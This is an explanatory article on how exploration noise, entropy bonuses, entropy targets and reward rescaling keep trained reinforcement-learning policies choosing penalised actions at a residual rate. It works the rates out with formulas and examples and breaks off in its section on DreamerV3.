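# How entropy bonuses and exploration noise keep learned policies choosing penalised actions

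## How a trained policy comes to act partly at random

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated road or a conversation, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. To teach the agent to avoid something, designers usually subtract from the reward whenever it happens. For example, an agent that drives a simulated car loses points for every collision.

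Training often makes an agent take penalised actions less frequently without stopping it entirely. Many agents choose their actions partly at random, so they can still pick an action that they have already learned carries a large penalty. How often this happens depends on where the randomness comes from. So does the effect of increasing the penalty, which makes the action much rarer under some methods and makes no difference under others.

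### How a penalty reaches the decision

At each step, the agent is in some state, which consists of the facts about its situation that matter for the decision, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It takes one of the available actions, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

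The reward is usually a sum of terms that includes a penalty. In a typical example from *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the simulated car earns reward for distance covered along its lane, weighted 1.5, and for speed, weighted 0.5. It gets 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 5 in any collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists penalties for speeding, jerky motion and states in which a crash is imminent.

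The next reward alone is a poor guide to action, because the penalty for a bad move may arrive much later. Agents therefore learn the action value, Q, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Most methods discount later rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 now. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 10 that arrives 15 steps after an action lowers the action's value by 8.6, or by 0.86 if the penalty occurs only one time in ten.

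A penalised action is one whose reward includes a large negative term meant to deter it. How strongly that term deters the agent depends on the value gap (Δ), which is the value of a safe action minus the value of the penalised one. The penalised action's value includes any benefit it brings, and it usually brings some, since otherwise there would be no need to deter it. Suppose a shortcut earns 4 points more than the ordinary route and carries a penalty of 10. If the ordinary route is worth 0, the shortcut is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the agent's choice depends on a gap of 0 − (−6) = 6, not on the full penalty of 10. The gap can also be larger than the penalty, for instance if a crash ends the drive and the agent loses all the reward still to come.

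Gains can offset nearly the whole penalty in real reward functions too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes reward functions from published driving research and calculates their indifference points, the crash rates at which the reward for driving and the penalty for crashing cancel out. Under one of these functions, a car could hit something every 110 metres and still break even. This fault in the reward involves no randomness, and a larger penalty would fix it. It is more puzzling when an agent takes an action despite a comfortably positive gap.

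### Where the chance comes in

When the gap is positive, the reward gives the agent no reason to take the penalised action. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, start from the standard result that if the agent can observe the full state, some deterministic policy is always among the best at collecting reward. The randomness comes from designers, who may, for different reasons, add noise to the agent's choices during training, reward randomness in the training objective, or let the finished policy draw its actions at random when it runs.

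During training, the agent acts partly at random to explore, because it can find out what an action is worth only by trying it. If it always takes the action with the best current estimate, a good action that gives poor results on its first few tries may never be tried again. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the best-valued action with probability 1 − ε and draws one uniformly from all actions with probability ε. An older survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such a strategy is "no more likely to try a promising alternative than a clearly hopeless alternative", since the draw ignores the action values. Even if the agent's estimate for the penalised action is perfectly accurate, the draw will still sometimes select it, because the noise comes from the code that picks the action and not from anything the agent has learned.

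The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* describes two ways to soften this. Designers can start with a large ε and lower it during training, or they can use a softmax policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature, the policy chooses all actions about equally often. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always chooses the action with the highest Q. A softmax policy still explores, but less of its exploration goes to actions that look bad.

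Chance can also be part of what training rewards. This needs a measure of randomness, and the usual one is entropy. For a policy π in a state s it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all the actions. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Take two actions. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33 nats, at 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and if one action is certain it is 0. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the upper limit, which is the logarithm of the number of actions; four actions can reach about 1.39 nats.

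An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight called the entropy coefficient (α), to the reward that training maximises. Some methods count only the entropy of the current choice. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) also counts the policy's entropy at every later step. Eysenbach and Levine note that the resulting policies give every action, including penalised ones, a probability above zero.

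Suppose a policy can choose between a safe action and a penalised action whose reward is 6 points lower, α is 1, and the policy never takes the penalised action. Switching to the penalised action once in a thousand choices lowers expected reward by 0.001 × 6 = 0.006 points. It also raises the entropy from 0 to about 0.0079 nats, so the objective rises and training favours the change. Switching once in a hundred choices instead lowers expected reward by 0.06 points and raises the entropy to only 0.056 nats, so the objective falls. The best probability for the penalised action lies between these two. A wider reward gap moves it closer to zero but never all the way, because a small enough increase from zero always adds more entropy than it subtracts in expected reward.

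Designers accept this randomness mostly to stop training from settling too soon. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly toward higher reward, tend to make a policy less random during training, sometimes before it has found the good actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the use of entropy to counter this to Williams and Peng, who found in 1991 that it improved exploration on a toy example and on several optimisation problems. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) gives the same motive, to prevent premature convergence to a deterministic policy.

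*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) suggests a different reason for using an entropy bonus, which is that it helps the optimisation converge faster. The paper also notes that the exploration the bonus encourages does not depend on what the agent is still uncertain about. This matters for penalties because an action the agent has tried a thousand times, at a loss each time, earns the same bonus as an untried action with the same probability. Learning that the action is bad lowers its value but does not change the bonus for choosing it occasionally.

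Eysenbach and Levine find the usual justifications for an entropy bonus rather weak. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce stochastic policies without a bonus, and that the claim that entropy makes the problem smoother does not explain why solving a smooth but wrong problem should give a good solution to the right one.

After training, a program can either draw its actions from the learned probabilities or always take the most probable action, the mode of the policy. Engineers who control machines tend to prefer the deterministic option. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe learning a stochastic policy but deploying its deterministic version as common practice, because random controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial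 differential equations* (2026) reports a similar preference in its field, but notes that stochastic policies may help with exploration during training and with robustness under uncertainty.

Language models, by contrast, usually draw each next piece of text at random, with a temperature that a user or developer can set. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, groups this kind of sampling with exploration noise and with reinforcement-learning policies that sample their actions. It describes each of them as a deterministic rule combined with a stream of random bits from outside, so the same bits produce the same actions.

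There are decent arguments for keeping random sampling in a finished policy. Eysenbach and Levine imagine a cookie in one of two jars. A policy that always looks in the left jar may never find it, while one that picks at random eventually will. They compare this to a physician who does not know the patient's illness and has to try another drug when the last one fails. Randomness also helps against an opponent, since a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock is easy to beat. Both arguments depend on hidden information or an opponent, so they give little reason to choose an action whose penalty is certain and known. They are somewhat stronger if the penalty itself might be a mistake, and Eysenbach and Levine think the reward that designers supply is often only an imperfect belief about the real goal.

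These sources of randomness can occur together, and designers can switch some of them off separately. An agent may explore with epsilon-greedy noise throughout training and run without it afterwards. A policy trained with an entropy bonus may sample its actions in training but always take the most likely action in tests. Eysenbach and Levine observe that many MaxEnt RL papers evaluate this deterministic version of the policy. A test can therefore show no penalised actions even though the same network would still produce some if it sampled as it did in training.

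### A floor and a small rate

The residual rate is the probability that a trained policy still chooses a penalised action at a given step. A residual rate above zero is a floor, in the strict sense, only if no increase in the penalty can lower it. Only some methods produce a floor.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* compares an epsilon-greedy policy with a softmax policy on a problem with two actions, with ε at 0.1 and the temperature at 1. The epsilon-greedy policy chooses the worse action with probability 0.05 in every row of the comparison, where the gap between the two actions' values ranges from 0.2 to 8. The softmax policy chooses it less often as the gap grows, with probability 0.45 at a gap of 0.2, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. At a gap of 6 the table rounds the probability to 0.00, but it is about 0.0025, or one choice in 400.

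Epsilon-greedy noise and softmax policies call for different fixes. Suppose an agent takes the penalised action once in every twenty choices. If the cause is epsilon-greedy noise, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 does not change the rate, and the designer has to lower ε or turn the noise off. Halving ε halves the rate. If the cause is a softmax policy with a fixed temperature, a larger penalty reduces the rate quickly, though never to exactly zero.

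### An example with four actions

A single state with four actions can serve as an example for comparing the methods. Three of the actions are safe and have a value of 0 each. The fourth is penalised and has a value of −10, so the value gap is 10. The policy would be the same whether the −10 came from a penalty of 10 on an action with no gain or a penalty of 14 on an action that gains 4.

Researchers call a problem with one state a multi-armed bandit. No choice affects any later situation, so an action's value is its average reward. In this example, the agent has also finished learning and its values are exact, so if it takes the fourth action, the reason cannot be ignorance.

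The example has three safe actions instead of one because epsilon-greedy draws its random action from all the available actions, so their number matters. Having three equally good actions also shows how an entropy bonus affects choices that involve no penalty. Without the bonus, always taking the same safe action earns as much reward as spreading the choices over all three. With the bonus, there is only one best policy, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* explains, and in this example it chooses the three safe actions equally often.

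## The rate in a single choice, by calculation

In the four-action example, an epsilon-greedy agent reaches the penalised action only through its random draw, because that action never has the best value. The draw happens with probability ε and gives every action the same chance. With N actions, the residual rate is therefore

ε / N.

With ε at 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes the penalised action in 0.1 / 4 = 2.5% of its choices.

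The penalty does not appear in this formula. An epsilon-greedy agent uses the action values only to find the best action, so once the penalised action is no longer the best, increasing the penalty does not change how often the agent takes it. Suppose the action gains 14 points before the penalty. With a penalty of 13 it is worth 1, which is more than the safe actions are worth, and the agent takes it 92.5% of the time (90% as the best action and 2.5% through the random draw). With a penalty of 15 it is worth −1, and the rate drops to 2.5%. A penalty of 1,500 leaves the rate at 2.5% but raises the average loss per choice from 0.025 points to about 37.

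The number of actions affects the rate. If one of the agent's twenty actions carries a penalty, the agent takes it in 0.5% of its choices. If ten of the twenty carry penalties, the agent takes a penalised action in 5% of its choices.

### From an entropy bonus to a softmax policy

With an entropy bonus, the size of the gap matters. For a single choice, the objective is the expected value plus α times the entropy:

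J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) = Σ π(a) [Q(a) − α log π(a)].

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the best policy for a slightly more general objective by comparing every candidate with a softmax policy. Their argument takes three steps here. First, write down the softmax policy with temperature α:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/α).

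Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Next, take logarithms and solve for the value:

Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z.

Finally, put this expression for Q(a) into the objective:

J(π) = α log Z − α Σ π(a) log [π(a) / p(a)].

The term α log Z is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and p, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals p. A policy trained to the optimum with an entropy coefficient of 2 has the same probabilities as a softmax policy with a temperature of 2.

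As α shrinks towards zero, this policy approaches splitting all its probability evenly among the best actions, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same formula without an entropy bonus, from two assumptions about choice. The first is monotonicity, roughly that better actions get higher probabilities. The second is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two actions' probabilities does not change when other actions become available. In a softmax policy, the penalised action's probability is always exp(−Δ/α) times that of any one safe action. The paper also cites a 2015 result by Fudenberg and colleagues that, within a broad class of bonus terms, only Shannon entropy, the measure used here, gives policies that satisfy the second assumption.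 Other bonus terms lead to other policies, some of which can give an action a probability of exactly zero.

To get the residual rate, suppose there are n equally good safe actions and set their value to 0. Each contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z, and the penalised action contributes exp(−Δ/α). Its share of the total is

residual rate = exp(−Δ/α) / [n + exp(−Δ/α)] = 1 / [1 + n·exp(Δ/α)].

The following rates are for three safe actions and one penalised action.

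| Value gap Δ | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, α = 1 | Softmax, α = 2 | Softmax, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.22% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.0015% | 0.22% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.00000007% | 0.0015% | 0.61% |

At the example's gap of 10, the agent takes the penalised action about once in 66,000 choices if α is 1, once in 446 if α is 2 and once in 23 if α is 5. An entropy bonus can therefore produce more penalised actions than epsilon-greedy noise. With α at 5, the softmax rate stays above the epsilon-greedy rate of 2.5% until the gap reaches about 12.8.

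Only the ratio of Δ to α matters, and Schulman and colleagues note that rescaling the rewards can remove the temperature from the problem. This makes it easy to change the rate by accident. Dividing every reward by 10 while leaving α at 1 shrinks the gap in the example from 10 to 1 and raises the rate from 0.0015% to 10.9%.

The rate for a single penalised action understates the total when many actions are penalised. With m penalised actions, the combined rate is m / [m + n·exp(Δ/α)]. This matters for language models, which choose each token (a piece of text) from a very large vocabulary. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens, ten are good, all the others are 10 points worse and α is 1. Each bad token has a probability of about 0.0003%, but together the bad tokens take 31% of the choices. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives a related bound on the reward lost to the bonus,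 with one term that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions and shrinks as more of them are optimal.

Schulman and colleagues' more general objective replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference chooses evenly among all actions, this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus up to a constant. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the penalised action is already rare in the reference, with a probability of 1%, then a gap of 10 and a temperature of 5 give a rate of 0.14%, compared with 4.3% for an even reference.

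### The balance in the gradient

Training usually reaches such a policy through many small adjustments. In the simplest case, the agent stores one adjustable number for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient says how the objective changes as each number changes, and training moves the number in the direction that raises the objective. From the gradient in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the adjustment for action a is proportional to

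π(a) × [Q(a) − Q̄ + α(−log π(a) − H)],

where Q̄ is the average value under the current policy and H is its current entropy. For the penalised action, Q(a) − Q̄ is negative and pushes the probability down. The entropy part is positive when the action is rare, so it pushes the probability up. With a gap of 10 and α at 2, the quantities inside the square brackets are as follows.

| Probability of the penalised action | Push from the penalty | Push from the entropy bonus | Net push |
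|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.90 | +6.92 | −2.98 |
| 0.224% | −9.98 | +9.98 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −9.99 | +11.60 | +1.61 |

When the policy chooses the penalised action 1% of the time, the penalty outweighs the entropy bonus and the action becomes rarer. At 0.1% the bonus is larger, so the action becomes more common. The two effects cancel at 0.224%, the rate that the softmax formula gives.

The push from the penalty never exceeds 10 points, however rare the action becomes, while −log π(a) grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states more generally that the gradient of the entropy diverges at the edge of the set of policies, where some action has zero probability.

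The factor π(a) in front of the brackets makes both pushes weak when the action is rare, so a policy may take a long time to reach the balance. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, with an entropy bonus, each update reduces a measure of the remaining error by at least a fraction equal to the coefficient times the step size times the smallest action probability. Even with the largest step size the result permits, a policy whose rarest action has a probability of 0.0015% may need about 66,000 updates to reduce this error to a little over a third of its initial value.

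Without a bonus, nothing pushes the probability back up, but it still does not reach zero in finite time. The same paper shows that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. For example, a policy might start out choosing equally often between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. After a million updates with exact gradients and the paper's step size, the probability of the worse action is between about 0.00002% and 0.002%, according to the paper's bounds. A policy trained without an entropy bonus can therefore still sample a penalised action occasionally. More training keeps lowering that rate, whereas with a fixed α the rate settles at the balance.

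### How large a penalty a target rate requires

The softmax formula also works in the other direction. If the designer wants a residual rate of p, the gap must be

Δ = α log [(1 − p) / (n·p)].

With three safe actions and α at 1, a rate of one in a thousand requires a gap of 5.8, and a rate of one in a million requires 12.7. With α at 5, the same rates require gaps of about 29 and 64. When p is small, each tenfold reduction in p adds α log 10, or about 2.3α, to the required gap. A designer using a softmax policy can therefore get very low rates with moderate penalties, as long as α is small compared with the rewards.

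The penalty may have to be larger than the gap the formula gives. Suppose α is 1, the target rate is one in a million and the penalised action gains 4 points. The expected penalty must cover both the gap of 12.7 and the gain of 4, so it must be 16.7. If the penalty follows the action only one time in ten, perhaps because a detector misses most cases, the designer has to set it at 167. Each further tenfold reduction in the action's rate then requires a penalty about 23 points larger, instead of 2.3.

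A target rate of exactly zero requires an infinite gap. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for problems with many steps in *Viability of Future Actions*. With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty exactly reproduces the best policy that never breaks the constraint, but a large enough penalty can come as close to it as desired.

### Entropy of one choice or of the whole future

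In a sequence of choices, the rate also depends on which choices' entropy the method rewards. Policy-gradient methods such as A3C and PPO usually add a bonus for the entropy of the current choice only, while soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the full maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) objective, which also rewards the entropy of later choices.

Schulman and colleagues point out that the one-step version ignores how an action affects later entropy. They compare the penalty for departing from the reference policy to mental effort. A one-step method counts the effort of the present decision but not the effort it will cause later.

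For penalised actions, the difference lies in the gap. In the full objective, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ α log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/α),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions available there. The logarithm makes a state with many acceptable actions worth more than a state with one. According to *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, this extra worth is at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions.

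Adding a second choice to the four-action example shows the effect. The agent has one option after a safe action and four after the penalised action, all with zero further reward. Without discounting, the four options add α log 4 to the value of the penalised action. With α at 5, this is 6.9 points, which cuts the gap from 10 to 3.1 and raises the rate from 4.3% to 15%. With a one-step bonus, the rate at the first choice stays at 4.3%. If the penalised action instead ends the episode, the agent loses the entropy it would have collected later, which Massiani and colleagues observe acts as an additional penalty.

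Future entropy can reverse which action looks better. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an action is any number from −1 to 1. At the start, negative actions lead to a good state and the others to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point. The best plan earns 1 point but requires precision. With α at 1, the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.6 under the MaxEnt objective, and the bad state about −1 + log 2 = −0.3, so SAC learned to head for the bad state, while PPO learned to head for the good one.

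This example is designed to show the problem, and it depends on a coefficient as large as the rewards. With α at 0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.8 for the good state and −0.9 for the bad one, which restores the right order. Still, when the softmax formula is used with a MaxEnt method, the gap has to come from values that include future entropy, because the gap in reward alone can give the wrong rate or even the wrong preferred action.

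### Typical coefficients

Schulman and colleagues describe 0.01 as the usual entropy coefficient for A2C, a variant of A3C, and they used it on Atari games. They used 0.1 for a version of Q-learning with an entropy bonus, also on Atari games. Both figures date from 2017 and are best treated as historical. They also compared one-step and full entropy bonuses, using a coefficient of 0.01 and 320 million frames of play. The full version scored as well as the one-step version, or possibly better, but they measured game scores, not how often agents took particular bad actions.

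The effect of a coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. If α is 0.01 and the gap is 1 point, the ratio is 100, and the formula gives the penalised action in the four-action example a probability of less than one in 10^43. With the same α and a gap of 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the probability is 0.22%. An optimal policy with a coefficient of 0.01 would therefore almost never take an action that is a point worse, so the entropy bonus alone cannot explain an agent that keeps taking one. More likely, training has not reached the optimum or the agent's estimate of the action's value is wrong.

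### Settings that change during training

Designers often lower ε or α as training goes on. The epsilon-greedy rate at any moment depends only on the current ε. If a designer lowers ε linearly from 1 to 0.1 over a million choices, the rate in the four-action example falls from 25% to 2.5% and averages 13.75%. Reporting this average as the agent's rate would overstate the final rate more than fivefold. If the designer then sets ε to 0, the agent stops taking the penalised action at the next choice.

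A softmax policy that computes its probabilities directly from learned values changes them as soon as the temperature changes. In a policy network trained with an entropy bonus, changing the bonus's weight α shifts the balance between reward and entropy, but the network's probabilities change only through further updates. Until they catch up, the formula with the current α gives the rate that training is moving towards.

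*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* analyses two schedules for α with a single state. The first keeps the bonus on until the best action is also the most probable and then switches it off, after which the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The stage with the bonus on can be long, because the paper's bound on its length grows exponentially as α gets smaller.

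The second schedule lowers the coefficient in proportion to 1/log t. If α at step t equals cΔ/log t, where c is a constant, then exp(−Δ/α) becomes t^(−1/c). With c at one half, the optimal policy at step 1,000 makes the penalised action a million times less likely than a safe one. The designer would need to know the gap Δ to set this schedule exactly, and the learned policy has to track an optimal policy whose probability of choosing the penalised action keeps falling towards zero. The paper proves only part of what is needed to guarantee such tracking and leaves problems with many states open.

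The policy's randomness can change during training even when the entropy coefficient is constant. In one of Shen's language-model runs, the entropy was stable at first but fluctuated sharply after about 200 steps. This is one reason Shen proposes adjusting the coefficient automatically.

### When the learned values are wrong

The calculations so far use exact values, but an agent has only estimates. Schulman and colleagues remark that Q-learning methods can work well even though their value estimates are very inaccurate. Under epsilon-greedy choice, such errors don't change the rate as long as the ranking is right. If the true gap is 10 and the agent estimates it as 3 or 30, the rate is still ε / N.

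A softmax policy is more sensitive to errors in the estimated values, and even errors that average to zero can raise its average rate of penalised choices. Suppose the true gap is 10 and α is 1, but the agent estimates a gap of 7 in half of otherwise identical situations and 13 in the other half. The rates are 0.03% and 0.00008%, so the average is about 0.015%, ten times the rate for a gap of 10. The average rises because the underestimates add far more penalised choices than the overestimates remove.

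An agent's estimate can also leave out the penalty. Suppose the penalised action gains 4 points each time and brings a penalty of 140 one time in ten. Its true value is 4 − 14 = −10, as in the running example. An agent that has tried it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of never having received the penalty. In that case it estimates the action's value at +4, above the safe actions. With ε at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent then takes the action 92.5% of the time, and a softmax agent with α at 1 takes it about 95% of the time. Raising the penalty to 1,400 would not change these rates, because neither agent has received the penalty yet.

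This mistake usually corrects itself, because an agent that favours the action soon receives the penalty. It lasts longer if the agent starts from very optimistic values, which some designers use to encourage exploration. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* warns that such an agent can keep treating actions as good for a long time without real evidence.

A typical policy-gradient method can calculate the entropy of all the actions at every update, but the agent observes the penalty only when it takes the penalised action. Even after it has learned about the penalty, at a rate of 0.22% this happens only about once in 446 choices. Between penalties, the entropy bonus raises the action's probability almost unopposed, and then a single penalty lowers it sharply. These effects cancel on average, but the rate at any moment can be above or below the one in the formula.

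## When a larger penalty does not help, and when the rate is exactly zero

The softmax formula makes a penalised action rarer as the gap grows, but only if α stays the same. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of SAC that adjusts α during training to meet a target for the policy's entropy, chosen by the designer. A larger penalty can then lead to a larger α, which may exactly offset the larger gap.

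### Entropy targets

With a target, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average entropy is at least H̄. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that α acts as the multiplier on this constraint. The program adjusts it by gradient descent on

J(α) = α (H − H̄),

where H is the policy's current average entropy. When H is below the target, α rises and training pushes the policy to be more random. When H is above it, α falls.

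Tuning α automatically saves designers some work. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes tuning it by hand for each task as critical but time-consuming. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which trains an underwater vehicle's controller, notes that the reward scale no longer needs tuning either. But if the reward scale no longer matters, a penalty's size may not matter either.

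Suppose a state offers one safe action and one penalised action, and the entropy target is 0.1 nats. The entropy of a choice between two actions depends only on their probabilities, and it reaches 0.1 nats when the less likely action has a probability of about 2%. If a larger penalty widens the gap between the actions' values, α grows with the gap and the probability stays at about 2%.

| Value gap Δ | α that meets the target | Rate of the penalised action |
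|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.05% |
| 100 | 26 | 2.05% |
| 1,000 | 259 | 2.05% |

Haarnoja and colleagues expect the policy's entropy usually to equal the target, because the policy that earns the most reward is deterministic if the agent observes the full state. The rate therefore stays at or above 2.05% unless the designer lowers the target. A target of 0.01 nats gives a rate of 0.13%, and 0.001 nats gives about 0.01%. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of SAC that lowers the target during training.

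In the four-action example, by contrast, the three safe actions alone allow an entropy of log 3, about 1.10 nats, so a policy can meet a target of 0.1 nats without ever taking the penalised action. The softmax policy has more entropy than this target at every value of α, so α keeps falling and the rate falls towards zero. With a target of 1.2 nats, the safe actions cannot supply enough entropy, so no penalty can push the rate below about 3%.

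An entropy target sets a floor on the penalised action's rate only when the policy can't get enough randomness from actions that lose less reward. The safe actions don't have to be equally good. If one is worth 0, another −1 and the penalised action −10, a target of 0.1 nats leads to an α of about 0.26. The agent then takes the worse safe action about 2% of the time and the penalised action less than once in 10^16 choices.

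The policy can also meet the entropy target by acting more randomly in other states, where doing so loses less reward, because the target applies to the average entropy over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this deliberately, calling it a poor solution to force the same entropy everywhere, since a policy should be more deterministic where good and bad actions are easy to tell apart. Suppose 10% of states offer two equally good safe actions and the other 90% offer one safe and one penalised action. With a target of 0.1 nats, the harmless states contribute at most 0.069 nats to the average. The rest must come from the other states, so the policy chooses the penalised action there at least 0.55% of the time, however large the penalty is.

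Because the entropy target applies to the average over states, a larger penalty in one state can raise the rate in another. Take two equally common states, each with one safe and one penalised action and a gap of 10. With a target of 0.1 nats, the rate is 2.05% in both. If the designer increases the gap in the first state to 20, α rises from 2.6 to 3.3. The rate falls to 0.22% in the first state but rises to 4.5% in the second, so the average rises slightly, to 2.4%. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, the program estimates the average from stored experience, so states the agent now rarely visits can still affect α.

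Designers mostly use SAC to control machines, where an action is a number or a list of numbers, such as steering angles. Entropy then measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over the possible numbers, and it can be negative. An even spread over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a target entropy of minus the number of action dimensions, which was −18 for the underwater vehicle. In one dimension, the target of −1 corresponds to an even spread over a width of 0.37. In the example by Zhang, Chang and Gao, the good actions in one state lie only between −0.1 and 0.1, a width of 0.2. A policy that had to meet the target of −1 in that state would act outside that interval at least 11.5% of the time, even if doing so lost 2,000 points instead of 20.

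Some designs guarantee a minimum entropy on every input, not just on average. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) pass a network's outputs through a formula that makes very certain policies impossible. For discrete choices, they prove that the entropy never falls below the chosen minimum. High entropy in harmless states therefore cannot make up for low entropy in dangerous ones. In every state with one safe and one penalised action, a minimum of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of choosing the penalised action at 2.05% or above.

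In one of their experiments, on an image classifier with ten classes, the minimum entropy was 0.6 nats. This works out to a probability of at most about 89% for the most likely class. A classifier reports only its top choice, so the limit did not hurt its accuracy, which rose slightly. But an agent that sampled its actions from a policy with the same minimum, and had one safe action out of ten, would take a bad action at least about 11% of the time.

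Kang and colleagues warn that forcing high entropy on every token a language model generates produces unintended tokens and can corrupt a whole response. If each token must have an entropy of at least 0.1 nats and only one of 100,000 tokens is right at each point, the model picks a wrong token at least 0.57% of the time, or nearly six times in a response of 1,000 tokens. For language models, Kang and colleagues therefore don't change the sampling and instead use a method that acts only during training updates.

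### Clipped and rescaled rewards

Some training programs also shrink large penalties before the agent learns from them. They clip rewards, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with that limit. If the limit is 1, penalties of 10 and 1,000 both become 1. In the four-action example, the gap is then 1, the same as after dividing every reward by 10, so with α at 1 the rate is again 10.9%. Lowering α would still reduce this rate, but increasing the penalty would not.

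Clipping is especially harmful when the penalty has to be large because it seldom follows the action. The earlier action that gains 4 points needs a penalty of 167 because the penalty follows only one time in ten. With a limit of 10, the agent receives 4 points nine times out of ten and −10 the tenth time. The average is 2.6, so the agent prefers the penalised action to a safe one worth 0. Real limits can be this size. The PPO agent used for comparison in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) clips rewards at 10 standard deviations.

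Rescaling can weaken a penalty even when no explicit limit applies. In GRPO, a method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. Suppose that, of 16 answers in a group, eight are right and earn 1 point, seven are wrong and earn 0, and one breaks a rule and receives only a penalty.

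| Penalty | Score of the rule-breaking answer | Difference between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.36 | 1.64 |
| 10 | −3.81 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | −3.87 | 0.004 |

A single answer in a group of 16 cannot score below −√15, or about −3.87. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 therefore barely strengthens the training signal against breaking the rule, but it nearly removes the incentive to prefer right answers over wrong ones.

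Hafner and colleagues rescale returns (total future rewards) more carefully in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined futures. They wanted one entropy coefficient, 0.0003, to work for very different tasks. They had tried entropy targets but found no settings that were stable across tasks. Instead, DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that range is smaller than 1.

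Because the range is measured between percentiles, rescaling shrinks a penalty only when enough returns include it. Suppose returns normally lie between 0 and 1 and the penalised action brings a return of −1,000. If 10% of returns include the penalty, the range is about 1,000 and the rescaled gap is only about 1. A penalty of 100 would give the same gap. If fewer than 5% include it, the range falls back to about 1 and the penalty is not scaled down. Even a gap of 1 is more than 3,000 times the entropy coefficient, so this rescaling should not keep the policy choosing a penalised action.

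### A fixed uniform share

DreamerV3 does have a floor, but it comes from another part of the design. When the agent chooses among separate actions, Hafner and colleagues mix 99% of the learned softmax policy with 1% of a uniform distribution. With N actions, each one has a probability of at least

0.01 / N.

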